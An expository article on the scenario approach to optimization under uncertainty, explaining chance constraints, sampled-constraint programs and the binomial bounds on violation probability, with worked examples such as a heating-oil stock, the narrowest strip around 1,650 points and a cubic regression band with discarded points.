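# The scenario approach to robust optimization and its sample-based violation guarantees

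## Robust programs, chance constraints and sampled constraints

The scenario approach is a method of optimization under uncertainty. Optimization is the search for the best decision that satisfies a set of constraints. In many practical problems, the constraints depend on something the decision-maker does not yet know, such as tomorrow's wind or next winter's demand for fuel. Each possible value of the unknown quantity adds a constraint, so there are often infinitely many. A user of the scenario approach enforces only a random sample of these constraints and relies on a theorem to bound how often the resulting decision will break a constraint outside the sample. The method originated in control engineering in the early 2000s, and people now also use it in finance, robotics and machine learning.

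### The robust program and the chance constraint

Write x for the decision, which is a list of d numbers, and c(x) for its cost. Write δ for the uncertain parameter and Δ for the set of values it can take. A function f(x, δ) records whether x is acceptable when the parameter has the value δ: the constraint holds if f(x, δ) ≤ 0 and fails otherwise. The robust program is then

minimize c(x) subject to f(x, δ) ≤ 0 for every δ in Δ.

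A heating oil supplier who must choose a stock x before winter faces one of the simplest problems of this kind. The winter's demand is δ, and the constraint is δ − x ≤ 0. The robust solution is a stock large enough to meet the highest demand in Δ.

An early mathematical objection to such caution also came from heating oil planning. In the 1950s Abraham Charnes, William Cooper and Gifford Symonds built a planning model for Standard Oil of New Jersey and published part of it as *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*. They began by treating the weather as an opponent in a game. In *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) recalled that this was unsatisfactory because the worst-case solution assumed a "clairvoyant malevolence" that did not suit the weather. Company policy posed a simpler problem. It required meeting all demand,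 but some weather would produce more demand than the company could cover from its own resources, and the records showed that this had already happened several times. If Δ includes such a winter and the stock has an upper limit, the robust program has no solution.

The planners wanted a rule that would hold almost all of the time. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in *Chance-Constrained Programming*, presented the idea as a general approach to planning under uncertainty. One gives δ a probability distribution P and tolerates failure up to a stated probability ε, the violation level:

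minimize c(x) subject to P{f(x, δ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − ε.

The requirement on the second half of that line is a chance constraint.

Both programs can be very hard to solve, and the reason involves convexity. A set is convex if the line segment between any two of its points stays inside it, and a function is convex if the line segment between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. When the cost and the set of permitted decisions are both convex, every local minimum is also a global minimum, so a solver that keeps reducing the cost cannot get stuck at a worse one. Such problems are therefore usually tractable.

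If f is convex in x for each fixed δ, the robust program is also convex, because an intersection of convex sets is convex. It can still be impractical to solve, because even checking one candidate x requires finding the worst δ for it, and f may depend on δ in any way. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2009), in *The scenario approach for systems and control design*, point out that many robust convex programs are NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems with no known efficient algorithm.

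A chance constraint usually makes the permitted set nonconvex, even if the constraint is convex in x for each value of δ. Suppose x is a single number and only two values of δ restrict it, each with probability 4%. The first requires x ≤ 1 and the second requires x ≥ 2. If the allowed violation probability ε is 5%, x = 1 is acceptable because it fails only in the second case, and x = 2 is acceptable because it fails only in the first. But x = 1.5 fails in both, with a total probability of 8%. The permitted set excludes every number strictly between 1 and 2, so it is not convex. In larger problems, the permitted set is a union of pieces, one for each collection of constraints improbable enough to ignore.

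Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) list exceptions in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*. Some families of distributions, including the normal, give convex sets for certain kinds of constraint. But a solver also has to compute the probability, and they cite a case where this is intractable even though the set is convex. They call having both properties a "rare commodity". Often the only way to check a candidate x is to simulate, and a smaller ε requires more simulation.

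### An uncertain cost as a constraint

In the programs above only the constraints are uncertain. Often the cost is uncertain too: decision x costs ℓ(x, δ), and the planner wants to make the largest possible cost as small as possible. One extra variable, t, brings this into the same form:

minimize t subject to ℓ(x, δ) ≤ t for every δ in Δ.

For any x, the smallest t that satisfies all these constraints is the worst cost of x, so minimizing t over x and t solves the original problem. The new variable t counts towards d. If δ affects a payoff u(x, δ) instead of a cost, one maximizes t subject to u(x, δ) ≥ t, which makes t a lower bound on the payoff.

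### Sampling the constraints

For the scenario program, one draws N values δ₁, …, δ_N independently from P. Each drawn value is a scenario and contributes one constraint:

minimize c(x) subject to f(x, δ_i) ≤ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

This is an ordinary convex problem with finitely many constraints, and standard software solves it as long as N is not too large. Wooding, Garatti and colleagues (2026), in *Scen-Opt*, have released an open-source tool that reads the scenarios from a data file and returns the solution along with a bound on how often it will fail. Since the scenario program has fewer constraints than the robust one, its optimal cost is never higher. The catch is that its solution, written x̂ from here on, may fail for values of δ that nobody drew. The measure of this is the violation probability,

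V(x) = P{δ : f(x, δ) > 0},

the probability that a newly drawn scenario's constraint fails at x. Many papers call it the risk.

In a tutorial, Campi, Garatti and Prandini work through an example from control. A compensator with two adjustable gains has to damp the noise in a system with four uncertain parameters, and the aim is to minimize the long-run variance of the output. Adding t makes three variables. They sample 5,206 versions of the system, a number that comes from a general bound for d variables, and find the gains that give the lowest worst-case variance over the sample, which is 1.16. The theorem then guarantees, with confidence 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, that the variance stays at or below 1.16 for all but at most 1% of the possible systems. At the nominal parameter values, this compensator performs worse than one tuned to those values, but the tuned compensator's variance can exceed 1.16 elsewhere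 in the range.

Two pairs of researchers independently developed the idea of sampling constraints. De Farias and Van Roy (2004), in *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming*, first submitted in 2001, wanted to solve planning problems that lead to linear programs with few variables and an unmanageable number of constraints. They proved that the sample size they needed depended on the number of variables and not on the number of constraints. Their geometric explanation is that each linear constraint corresponds to a point on a low-dimensional sphere, and after enough draws every point on the sphere lies close to one already drawn. Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi published a very similar scheme for general convex programs in 2005. Calafiore and Campi (2006), in *The Scenario Approach to Robust Control Design*, applied it to a wide class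 of NP-hard control problems. De Farias and Van Roy's guarantee covers every decision that satisfies the sampled constraints, whereas Calafiore and Campi's covers only the optimal one.

### Two different probabilities

The solution x̂ depends on the sample, so a different sample would have given a different x̂ and a different V(x̂). No useful statement about V(x̂) can therefore hold with certainty. The guarantees have the form

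Prob{V(x̂) > ε} ≤ β,

where "Prob" refers to the drawing of all N scenarios. Readers easily confuse ε with β. The violation level ε concerns the next scenario: with the decision already fixed, how often will a fresh draw break it? The number β concerns the luck of the sample. It is possible, if absurdly unlikely, to draw the same scenario N times over, and then the solution tells one nothing about the other constraints. β bounds the probability of drawing a sample so unrepresentative that V(x̂) ends up above ε, and 1 − β is the confidence.

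If ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, then on average at least 999 samples in 1,000 lead to a decision that fails for at most 5% of new scenarios. This does not mean that the decision fails 5% of the time, or that it is safe 99.9% of the time. We cannot tell from the guarantee alone whether a particular sample is one of those that lead to such a decision.

### The largest of N draws

With one variable the whole theory fits in a few lines. Return to the oil supplier, and let demand be a continuous quantity whose distribution the supplier does not know. The scenario program is

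minimize x subject to x ≥ δ_i for i = 1, …, N,

and its solution is the largest of the N sampled demands. The violation probability V(x̂) is the probability that a new winter's demand exceeds that record.

Let q be the level that demand exceeds with probability exactly ε. The solution is too risky, with V(x̂) > ε, when x̂ lies below q. But x̂ is the largest draw, so it lies below q only if every draw does. One draw falls below q with probability 1 − ε, and because the draws are independent the probabilities multiply:

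Prob{V(x̂) > ε} = (1 − ε)^N.

Keeping this at or below β requires N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε). For ε = 0.05 and β = 0.001, the right-hand side is 6.908 / 0.0513, or about 134.7, so 135 draws are enough.

The unknown distribution has dropped out. The supplier never had to find q, only to know that some such level exists. (If demand can take particular values with positive probability, the equality becomes "at most", and the guarantee survives.)

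The required sample size N grows only with the logarithm of 1/β but roughly in proportion to 1/ε. With ε at 5%, cutting β from 0.001 to 10⁻⁶ raises N from 135 to 270. With β at 0.001, cutting ε from 5% to 1% raises N from 135 to 688. Because reducing β adds relatively few samples, researchers in this field ask for a β of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻¹⁰ and treat the result as practically certain.

The violation probability averages 1/(N + 1), because a new draw is as likely as any of the other N to be the largest of all N + 1. For 135 draws, that average is about 0.7%, far below the guaranteed limit of 5%. The limit is higher because it must hold with 99.9% confidence.

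The same calculation can be reversed to give a lower bound on performance. In *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024) consider a drone that must reach a target in wind of unknown strength and direction. They train a flight policy on one set of sampled conditions and test it on another. If they knew the policy's exact performance in each of N test conditions, they could use the lowest value as the bound. The probability that performance in a new condition falls below this bound would exceed ε for only a fraction (1 − ε)^N of such test sets. They can only estimate each value from trial flights, so they extend the theorem to uncertain values.

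In *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, Campi and Garatti proved a bound for convex problems with d variables. When d = 1, the bound is (1 − ε)^N.

### Where the scenarios come from

Some users generate their scenarios themselves. The compensator's designers described the uncertain system by two numbers and drew them uniformly from a square. Their 1% is therefore 1% of the square's area, and it would have meant something else if they had sampled differently. Campi and Garatti say P can be either the actual probability with which δ occurs or a measure of how much importance the user attaches to different values of δ. In the second case, the guarantee is only as meaningful as the user's weights, which is an especially serious problem when P is a probability over a person's possible utility functions.

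Other users observe their scenarios, such as patients from a population or past returns on a stock. These users do not choose P and need not know it. Campi, Carè and Garatti (2021) show this by simulation in *Data-Driven Decision-Making and the Scenario Approach*. They fitted a band with three adjustable parameters to 100 artificial patients, 1,000 times over, then repeated the experiment with patients from a quite different distribution. The second distribution suited the band's straight-line shape, so the band was much narrower, but the violation probability followed the same curve in both experiments, with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of exceeding 11%.

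The theorem does need the scenarios to be independent draws from one distribution, and the new scenario to come from that distribution too. Otherwise, the multiplication that produced (1 − ε)^N is not valid. An oil supplier who records demand on 135 consecutive days does not have 135 independent draws, because cold days come in spells. If the supplier used records from the past 135 winters instead, the draws would not come from one distribution, because the customers and the climate have changed over that time.

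Campi and colleagues call the assumption limiting and suggest ways to come closer to satisfying it. If a forecast exists, its errors can serve as scenarios, since they are often only weakly correlated over time. One can split a long record into separate episodes at points where the process starts afresh. One can also remove seasonal trends first, and treat a slowly changing distribution as fixed over a short enough period. The confidence 1 − β does not account for error in these approximations.

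The problem is harder when the decision changes the distribution of δ. For example, a supplier who buys a very large stock may have to cut prices to sell it, and lower prices raise demand. *Performative Scenario Optimization* (2026) treats problems of this sort. Its feasibility theorem takes scenarios drawn under an existing decision and bounds the violation probability of the new solution under that same distribution, but the distribution changes once the new decision takes effect.

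## The narrowest strip around 1,650 points: how many samples are enough

With one variable, a single scenario fixed the solution: the largest of the sampled demands. With more variables, several scenarios fix it together. Campi and Garatti illustrated their 2008 theorem with a problem in three variables. Someone draws 1,650 points in the plane, independently and from an unknown distribution, and wants the narrowest strip that contains them all, with the width measured vertically. If point i has horizontal coordinate u_i and vertical coordinate y_i, the problem is

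minimize x₁ subject to |y_i − (x₂u_i + x₃)| ≤ x₁ for i = 1, …, 1,650.

The centre line of the strip has slope x₂ and intercept x₃, and x₁ is half the width. Each point is a scenario. A new point violates its constraint if it falls outside the strip, so V(x̂) is the probability that a new point falls outside.

The theorem guarantees, with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, that the strip contains at least 99% of the probability, whatever the distribution. That the strip contains every point in the sample is only weak evidence of this, because the strip was constructed from those same points.

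### The theorem

Suppose a scenario program is convex, has d variables, and has exactly one solution for every sample. Then

Prob{V(x̂) > ε} ≤ the sum, from i = 0 to d − 1, of C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i),

where C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of N. The right-hand side is a standard binomial probability. If a coin lands heads with probability ε, it is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses.

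For the strip, d = 3, N = 1,650 and ε = 0.01. The three terms are about 0.06 × 10⁻⁶, 1.05 × 10⁻⁶ and 8.72 × 10⁻⁶, which add up to 9.8 × 10⁻⁶. The coin would give 16.5 heads on average in 1,650 tosses, so two or fewer would be very unlikely.

The inequality is an equality for the strip. This is true of every fully supported problem, and the reason lies in the proof.

### At most d support constraints

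A support constraint is a sampled constraint whose removal changes the solution. The narrowest strip has three support constraints. Two points lie on one edge, and a third lies on the other edge, horizontally between them. If each edge touched only one point, a slight tilt would allow a narrower strip. These three are the only points whose individual removal lets the strip shrink.

If a convex problem with d variables has a solution, it has at most d support constraints. This follows from Helly's theorem. If every d + 1 sets in a finite collection of convex sets in d-dimensional space have a point in common, then all the sets do. For each scenario, take the set of decisions it permits, and add the set of decisions with a lower objective value than x̂. These N + 1 sets have no point in common, because x̂ has the lowest objective value of any decision that all the scenarios permit. By Helly's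 theorem, some d + 1 of them have no point in common. The set of decisions with lower objective values must be one of these, since all the other sets contain x̂. The other d sets come from d scenarios that together permit no decision with a lower objective value than x̂. Removing any other scenario therefore does not change the solution.

A problem is fully supported if, for every sample size of at least d, it has exactly d support constraints with probability one. The strip problem is fully supported as long as the points have a continuous distribution.

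### The proof for fully supported problems

The proof starts by drawing only d scenarios and solving the problem with them. The solution has a violation probability α, which is random because the sample is random. Let F be its distribution function, so F(α) is the probability that the violation is at most α. At this stage F is unknown, and one would expect it to depend on the problem.

If we draw m ≥ d scenarios, we can group the possible samples by which d of the m scenarios are the support constraints. With probability one, a sample belongs to exactly one of the C(m,d) groups. The scenarios are drawn independently from the same distribution, so the groups are equally likely, each with probability 1/C(m,d).

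A second calculation gives the same probability. A sample belongs to the group in which the first d scenarios are the support constraints exactly when the solution for those d scenarios satisfies all the others. If the others are not support constraints, deleting them one at a time does not move the solution, so the first d scenarios alone give a solution that satisfies the deleted ones. Conversely, if the solution for the first d satisfies the remaining scenarios, adding them does not change it, so none of them is a support constraint and the d support constraints must be the first d.

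Given that the solution for the first d scenarios has violation α, each further scenario accepts it with probability 1 − α. All m − d of them accept it with probability (1 − α)^(m−d). Averaging over α and equating the two results gives

∫₀¹ (1 − α)^(m−d) dF(α) = 1/C(m,d) for every m ≥ d.

As m takes the values d, d + 1, d + 2 and so on, the left-hand side of this moment equation gives the averages of (1 − α)⁰, (1 − α)¹, (1 − α)² and all higher powers. These averages determine a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, so at most one F can satisfy the equation. Substitution shows that F(α) = α^d does.

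So F depends only on the number of variables in the problem. For the strip, F(α) = α³. For any continuous distribution, the narrowest strip around three points leaves out three quarters of the probability on average, so a fourth point lands inside it one time in four. The grouping argument gives the same result, because each of the four points is equally likely to be the one that is not a support point.

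The last step returns to the actual sample of N scenarios. For the solution to have a violation above ε, some group of d scenarios must produce a solution with that violation and the remaining N − d must all accept it. There are C(N,d) equally likely groups, so

Prob{V(x̂) > ε} = C(N,d) ∫ (1 − α)^(N−d) d α^(d−1) dα, with α running from ε to 1.

Each integration by parts gives one term of the binomial sum, starting with i = d − 1, and the final integral gives the i = 0 term.

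This distribution of V(x̂) is the beta distribution with parameters d and N − d + 1. According to Calafiore (2026), in *Exact Risk-Complexity Laws for Projective Boundaries in Scenario Optimization and Distribution-Free Certification*, the probability lying above the s-th largest of N draws follows the same law, with s in place of d. The probability that the strip misses therefore has the same distribution as the probability above the third-largest of 1,650 draws. Conformal prediction, which puts error margins around a model's predictions, also relies on this law. In Calafiore's account, the two methods have in common that a new observation falls outside exactly when it would join the few observations that determine the result.

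### Earlier bounds

The first general result was much weaker. Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain convex programs*, showed only that the average violation is at most d/(N + 1). To get a confidence level, they applied Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds ε with probability at most its average divided by ε. This gives the requirement N ≥ d/(εβ) − 1, which is 30 million points for the strip with ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻⁵.

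De Farias and Van Roy had used statistical learning theory, which relies on a measure of how complicated the family of constraints is, called the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension. This dimension is often hard to bound and can be infinite. Calafiore and Campi avoided this problem because they only had to count support constraints, so their result covered every convex program.

In 2006 the same two authors replaced the requirement with a better bound,

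Prob{V(x̂) > ε} ≤ C(N,d) (1 − ε)^(N−d).

For the strip around 1,650 points, the right-hand side of the bound is 48.4. Every probability is at most 1, so the bound gives no information. It would take about 3,400 points to bring the right-hand side down to 10⁻⁵.

The moment equation shows why the 2006 bound is so loose. The bound has one term for each of the C(N,d) possible groups of support constraints, and each term is as large as it would be if that group's solution had a violation only just above ε. But solutions based on d scenarios seldom have a violation that low. A strip around three random points misses 1% or less of the probability only once in a million draws, because F(0.01) = 0.01³. The 2008 theorem uses the exact distribution F, which the 2006 bound leaves out.

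### How N grows

To choose a sample size, a user fixes ε and β and finds the smallest N for which the binomial sum is at most β. Campi and Garatti compare the resulting sample sizes with those from the older bound for ten variables and β = 10⁻⁵. The last column is calculated from their sample sizes and the average violation d/(N + 1), which is exact for fully supported problems.

| Violation level ε | N, 2008 theorem | N, 2006 bound | Mean violation if fully supported |
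|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 285 | 579 | 3.5% |
| 5% | 581 | 1,344 | 1.7% |
| 1% | 2,942 | 8,675 | 0.34% |
| 0.1% | 29,513 | 112,686 | 0.034% |

As with one variable, N is almost exactly proportional to 1/ε, with Nε between 28.5 and 29.6 in every row.

Raising the confidence again takes far fewer extra scenarios. With ten variables and ε = 1%, lowering β from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises N from 2,942 to 4,445, an increase of about 50%. Adding variables also takes fairly few extra scenarios at the same ε and β = 10⁻⁵. One variable requires 1,146 scenarios, three require about 1,650 and ten require 2,942.

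Calafiore (2010), in *Random Convex Programs*, derives a formula that shows this growth directly. For problems that always have a solution, it is enough to take

N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + d − 1).

The formula is convenient but overestimates how many scenarios are needed. For ten variables, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, it gives 4,103, while the sum gives 2,942. Computing the sum is worthwhile when samples are hard to obtain or the problem is slow to solve. The compensator's designers drew 5,206 systems when about 2,900 would have been enough.

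The smallest valid N can still be too large for the solver, especially in semidefinite programs, where each scenario adds a constraint on a whole matrix. *On Repetitive Scenario Design* (Calafiore, 2016) proposes solving a smaller problem repeatedly, with fresh scenarios each time, until a solution passes a test. For the strip at ε = 1%, 310 points give β = 0.4, so each attempt succeeds with probability at least 0.6. With a perfect test, the expected number of attempts is at most 1.67, and the probability of needing more than 23 is below 10⁻⁹. Real tests require further samples, which takes up some of the computation saved in the optimization, and they can be wrong. The paper also analyses that case.

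### N decides how cautious the solution is

The average in the table follows from the same argument as the oil supplier's 1/(N + 1). A new point falls outside the strip around 1,650 points only if it is one of the three support points of all 1,651, and the chance of that is 3/1,651, or 0.18%. *A note on the expected probability of constraint violation* (Calafiore, 2009) shows that, more generally, the average violation is the expected number of support constraints divided by N + 1.

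So a user who tolerates a violation of 1% and draws 1,650 points gets a strip that misses, on average, less than 0.2% of the probability. The user needs ε only to choose N, and it does not appear in the scenario program. Once N is fixed, so is the whole distribution of V(x̂) for a fully supported problem. The same strip therefore has many guarantees. For example, it contains at least 99% of the probability with confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵, and at least 99.5% with confidence of about 98.9%.

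Drawing more scenarios therefore has a drawback that it does not have when estimating an average. Each extra scenario either widens the strip or leaves it unchanged, so as N grows, the solution moves towards the robust one, with its full width. A user who would accept a violation of 1% and has more data than the theorem requires gets a more cautious solution than they need, and may do better by discarding some of the scenarios.

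An example from Calafiore and Campi shows how much extra scenarios can worsen the solution. The problem is to minimize a single variable x, which must be at least zero, or at least 1,000,000 when δ falls in a set of probability one in a million. The robust solution is 1,000,000. With 1,650 scenarios, the chance of drawing even one of the rare values is about 0.17%, so the scenario solution is almost always zero. With ten million scenarios, it is almost always 1,000,000. Both solutions have a violation probability below 1%.

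### The smallest disk

The smallest disk that contains the 1,650 points also has three variables, the radius and the two coordinates of the centre. The problem is again convex, and Campi and Garatti give the same guarantee, 99% of the probability with confidence of at least 1 − 10⁻⁵. Here, however, the theorem gives only a bound, because the number of support points can vary. Sometimes three points on the circle determine the disk. At other times two points lie far apart with all the rest near the middle, so the segment joining the two is a diameter and only those two are support points.

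Since there are two or three support points, the average violation lies between 2/1,651 and 3/1,651 (0.12% to 0.18%). The exact value depends on the distribution, which the user does not know. Having fewer than three support constraints can only make the solution safer than the binomial sum implies, though proving this takes up most of the 2008 paper.

The grouping argument needs exactly d support constraints, but a problem may have fewer. Campi and Garatti therefore replace the solution x̂ with a ball centred on it. They enlarge the ball until it reaches the boundaries of d constraints, allowing it to stick out of at most d − 1 of them. A new scenario counts as violated if any part of the ball breaks its constraint, so the ball's violation probability is at least V(x̂). If exactly d constraints determine the ball, almost the same proof applies to it as to the strip. Its violation probability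 then follows the binomial formula exactly, and V(x̂) can be no higher.

Even the ball can have too few support constraints if several constraints touch it in the same way, for instance because the same scenario was drawn twice. The proof handles these cases by shifting every constraint by a small random amount, a step called heating. The shifts break all ties with probability one, so the bound holds for the shifted problem. As the shifts shrink to zero, the solution of the shifted problem converges to x̂, and any sample that was bad originally, with V(x̂) > ε, is still bad once the shifts are small enough. The bound therefore holds for the original problem too.

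Calafiore's 2010 paper gives a shorter proof. It assigns every scenario a random label between 0 and 1. If a disk has only two support points, the point with the largest label among the others counts as a third. A new point then counts as a violation if it falls outside the disk or if its label is larger than that third point's. The probability of violation in this broader sense follows the exact law for three support constraints, and the real violation probability cannot exceed it. The proof assumes that the support constraints alone give the same optimal cost as the full set, which can fail when scenarios repeat. For many such problems, a small perturbation again fixes the proof.

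### When d overstates the problem

In some problems the number of support constraints is always less than d. Suppose a company runs ten power plants with different costs and capacities and must choose their outputs before it knows demand. Each scenario requires the total output to be at least the sampled demand. Here d is ten, but only the scenario with the highest demand can be a support constraint.

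Calafiore defines Helly's dimension, ζ, as the smallest upper bound on the number of support constraints that holds with probability one for every N. The theorem remains true with ζ in place of d. For the power company, ζ is 1, which reduces the required sample from 2,942 scenarios to 1,146 at ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) notes that Helly's dimension is often hard to calculate, so users generally have to settle for an upper bound. One such bound is the support rank, which is d minus the number of independent directions in which the decision can move without affecting any scenario's constraint. The company can shift output between plants in nine independent ways while keeping the total fixed, so the support rank is 10 − 9 = 1, which equals Helly's dimension in this problem. But *On the Sample Size of Random Convex Programs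 with Structured Dependence* (2015) gives a problem in which Helly's dimension is much lower than d and the support rank is not, and develops other bounds for such cases.

The same idea helps when a problem has several chance constraints with different violation levels. *Randomized Solutions to Convex Programs with Multiple Chance Constraints* (2012) assigns each constraint its own dimension, so a constraint that involves few of the variables needs fewer scenarios.

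### Samples without a solution

Any set of points fits inside some strip or disk, but in other problems the sampled constraints may contradict one another. The 2008 theorem assumes that this never happens, for any sample of any size. Campi and Garatti stated, but did not prove, in a remark that without this assumption the probability that a solution exists and has a violation above ε is still at most the same binomial sum.

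Calafiore replied in 2010 that the remark appears to be incorrect, and gave a counterexample with one variable. The aim is to minimize x under one of two equally likely constraints, x ≥ 1 or −2 ≤ x ≤ −1. If two scenarios are drawn, half the time they differ and there is no solution. Otherwise they are the same, and the solution is x = 1 or x = −2. Each of these solutions violates the constraint that was not drawn, so its violation probability is 0.5. For any ε below 0.5, the probability that a solution exists and has a violation probability above ε is one half. If the remark were correct, this probability would be at most (1 − ε)², which is 0.36 at ε = 0.4.

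The example does not depend on drawing the same constraint twice, a case Calafiore's proof excludes. If the lower limits 1 and −2 each vary slightly and continuously from draw to draw, no constraint repeats and the probability is still one half, so the remark is wrong as stated.

The error comes from miscounting the support constraints. In an infeasible problem, a support constraint is one whose removal makes the problem feasible, and Calafiore proves, again with Helly's theorem, that there can be up to d + 1 of these. The example has one variable but two support constraints, because x ≥ 1 and x ≤ −1 contradict each other and removing either restores a solution. Calafiore's corrected bound extends the binomial sum by one term, up to i = d, whenever infeasible samples are possible. If every sample is feasible, the maximum is still d.

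With ten variables, ε = 1% and β = 10⁻⁵, the correction raises the sample size only slightly, from 2,942 to 3,107. It also extends the theory to an important class of problems, linear programs with normally distributed coefficients. Normal variables have no upper limit, so it is always possible, however unlikely, to draw a sample whose constraints contradict each other.

Many later papers keep the original assumption. *Sequential Randomized Algorithms for Convex Optimization in the Presence of Uncertainty* (2013) describes it as "rather common" in the literature, and *Performative Scenario Optimization* still uses the sum up to d − 1 and requires a unique solution with probability one. This is legitimate if the sampled problem cannot become infeasible. Seeing one feasible sample does not establish that, so a user should add the extra term unless the structure of the problem rules out infeasibility.

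## Dropping points from a regression band: what discarding scenarios costs

Discarding some scenarios improves the objective value, but the solution will fail more often on new scenarios, and the user needs to know how much more often. Campi and Garatti proved a bound on this in *A Sampling-and-Discarding Approach to Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2011). They illustrated it with a band like the strip in the previous section, except that its centre line is a cubic curve.

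They draw 2,000 points (u_i, y_i) and look for the narrowest band that contains all of them:

minimize h subject to |y_i − (a₀ + a₁u_i + a₂u_i² + a₃u_i³)| ≤ h for i = 1, …, 2,000.

The four coefficients and the half-width h make five variables, so d = 5. For a new u, the band gives an interval that predicts the unseen y. A narrower band gives a more precise prediction, and V(x̂) is the probability that the prediction is wrong.

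The band around all 2,000 points is 6.08 wide. Campi and Garatti then drop points greedily, choosing at each step the removal that narrows the band most. For each band they compute the smallest violation level ε that their theorem guarantees with β = 10⁻¹⁰.

| Points dropped | Share of sample | Width of band | Guaranteed violation level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 6.08 | 0.017 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 4.32 | 0.031 |
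| 20 | 1.0% | 3.90 | 0.041 |
| 30 | 1.5% | 3.46 | 0.051 |
| 40 | 2.0% | 3.08 | 0.059 |
| 50 | 2.5% | 2.84 | 0.068 |
| 60 | 3.0% | 2.54 | 0.075 |
| 70 | 3.5% | 2.36 | 0.083 |
| 80 | 4.0% | 2.14 | 0.090 |
| 90 | 4.5% | 2.06 | 0.097 |

Dropping 90 points cuts the band's width by two thirds. The first ten removals narrow the band most, by 29%, and raise the guaranteed level from 1.7% to 3.1%. The last ten narrow it by less than 4% and raise the level from 9.0% to 9.7%, so a user might reasonably stop at 80.

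### The theorem

Suppose a user draws N scenarios for a convex problem with d variables, drops k of them by any rule, and solves the problem with the other N − k. If the solution violates every dropped constraint, then

Prob{V(x̂) > ε} ≤ C(k+d−1, k) × the sum, from i = 0 to k + d − 1, of C(N,i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(N−i).

With k = 0, the factor in front is 1 and the bound is the same as the 2008 bound. With k = 90 and d = 5, the sum is the chance of getting fewer than 95 heads in 2,000 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At ε = 0.097, the expected number of heads is 194. The chance of fewer than 95 is tiny, and it has to be, because the bound multiplies it by a factor of about 3.05 million.

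Calafiore independently proved the same bound with Helly's dimension in place of d. That version also covers samples whose constraints contradict one another, provided the dimension is increased by one, as usual. In Calafiore's example, if one draws 500 points and drops 42, the smallest disk around the rest contains at least 80% of the probability, with confidence of about 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁹. Raising this to 90% at a similar confidence requires either dropping only 11 of the 500 points or drawing 1,024.

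Campi and Garatti disagree with Calafiore about how widely the 2011 theorem applies, because it keeps the 2008 assumption that samples of every size have a solution. Campi and Garatti say that this holds in most practical cases, notably whenever the aim is to minimize a worst-case cost. Calafiore says the assumption is so demanding that the theorem applies only to specialized problems. In a linear program with two variables, for example, five sampled constraints may give a solution even though some pair of them alone would let the cost fall without limit. The regression band minimizes a worst-case error, so it is one of the cases Campi and Garatti describe.

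### Why the factor is there

An interval on a line, with its two endpoints as variables, is the simplest problem in which the factor is larger than 1. If the interval must leave out exactly k of the N sampled points, anywhere from 0 to k of them can be on the left, with the rest on the right. This gives k + 1 candidate intervals, which equals the factor C(k+1, k). In general, a fully supported problem has exactly C(k+d−1, k) solutions that violate exactly k of the sampled constraints. For the cubic band with k = 90, there are 3,049,501 candidates.

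A removal rule picks one of these candidates. Since the theorem allows any rule, it must hold even for one that always picks the candidate with the highest violation probability.

The proof begins with one fixed set of k scenarios and solves the problem without them. The 2008 theorem, applied to the other N − k scenarios, limits how likely the solution is to have a high violation probability v. The k omitted scenarios are independent of this solution, so it violates all of them with probability v^k. Averaging v^k over the values of v above ε bounds the probability that this set yields a candidate that is too risky. Multiplying by C(N,k), the number of such sets, and simplifying gives the factor times the sum, which bounds the expected number of candidates that are too risky. The probability that at least one exists is no larger than that expected number.

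This is also why any removal rule is allowed, including one that uses all the data to decide which points to drop. If no candidate is too risky, it does not matter which one the rule selects. The solution is sure to be one of the candidates counted because it must violate every dropped constraint. To meet this condition, the user can check the band and, if some dropped points still lie inside it, drop others until k points lie outside. Someone who dropped the most pessimistic utility functions from a sample would have the same freedom.

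The expected number can be much larger than the probability because risky candidates tend to occur together. Many of the three million bands differ by only a few points, so a sample that makes one too risky will often make many others too risky as well, and the proof counts each of them separately.

Campi and Garatti show that the bound can be improved only so far. In a fully supported problem, the number of risky candidates never exceeds the factor, so the probability that any exist is at least the expected number divided by the factor. That quotient equals the sum, so a bound that covers every removal rule cannot be smaller than the sum. They say that nobody knows where the exact value lies between the sum and the current bound.

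### From 4.5% to 9.7%

The narrowest band in the table misses 4.5% of the sample, but the theorem guarantees only that it misses at most 9.7% of the probability. The factor of three million accounts for little of this gap, since the same calculation without it would give about 8.4%. The binomial sum falls so steeply as ε grows that a small increase in ε offsets even a very large factor.

Most of the gap comes from requiring near certainty. With β at 10⁻¹⁰, the guarantee has to allow for very unlucky samples, in which the observed frequency over 2,000 draws can be far from the true probability. This part of the gap shrinks as N grows. Calafiore computed the largest number of scenarios one may drop in a five-variable problem with ε = 10% and β = 10⁻⁹. The last column below is calculated from those figures.

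| N | Largest k | Share dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 6 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 3.2% |
| 2,000 | 96 | 4.8% |
| 5,000 | 322 | 6.4% |
| 10,000 | 735 | 7.4% |
| 40,000 | 3,426 | 8.6% |

Campi and Garatti prove that the share tends to ε itself as N grows, which is the best one could hope for. Their explicit formula for a permitted k is

k ≤ εN − d + 1 − √(2εN ln((εN)^(d−1)/β)).

The square root is the allowance for luck. It grows more slowly than N, so its share of the sample goes to zero. The formula is on the safe side. For 2,000 points, ε = 10% and β = 10⁻¹⁰ it permits 63 removals, although the table of bands shows that 90 are allowed. Calafiore gives a formula for N, which is simpler and looser still:

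N ≥ (2/ε) ln(1/β) + (4/ε)(k + d − 1).

To drop 90 points at the same ε and β, it asks for 4,221 scenarios where 2,000 are enough.

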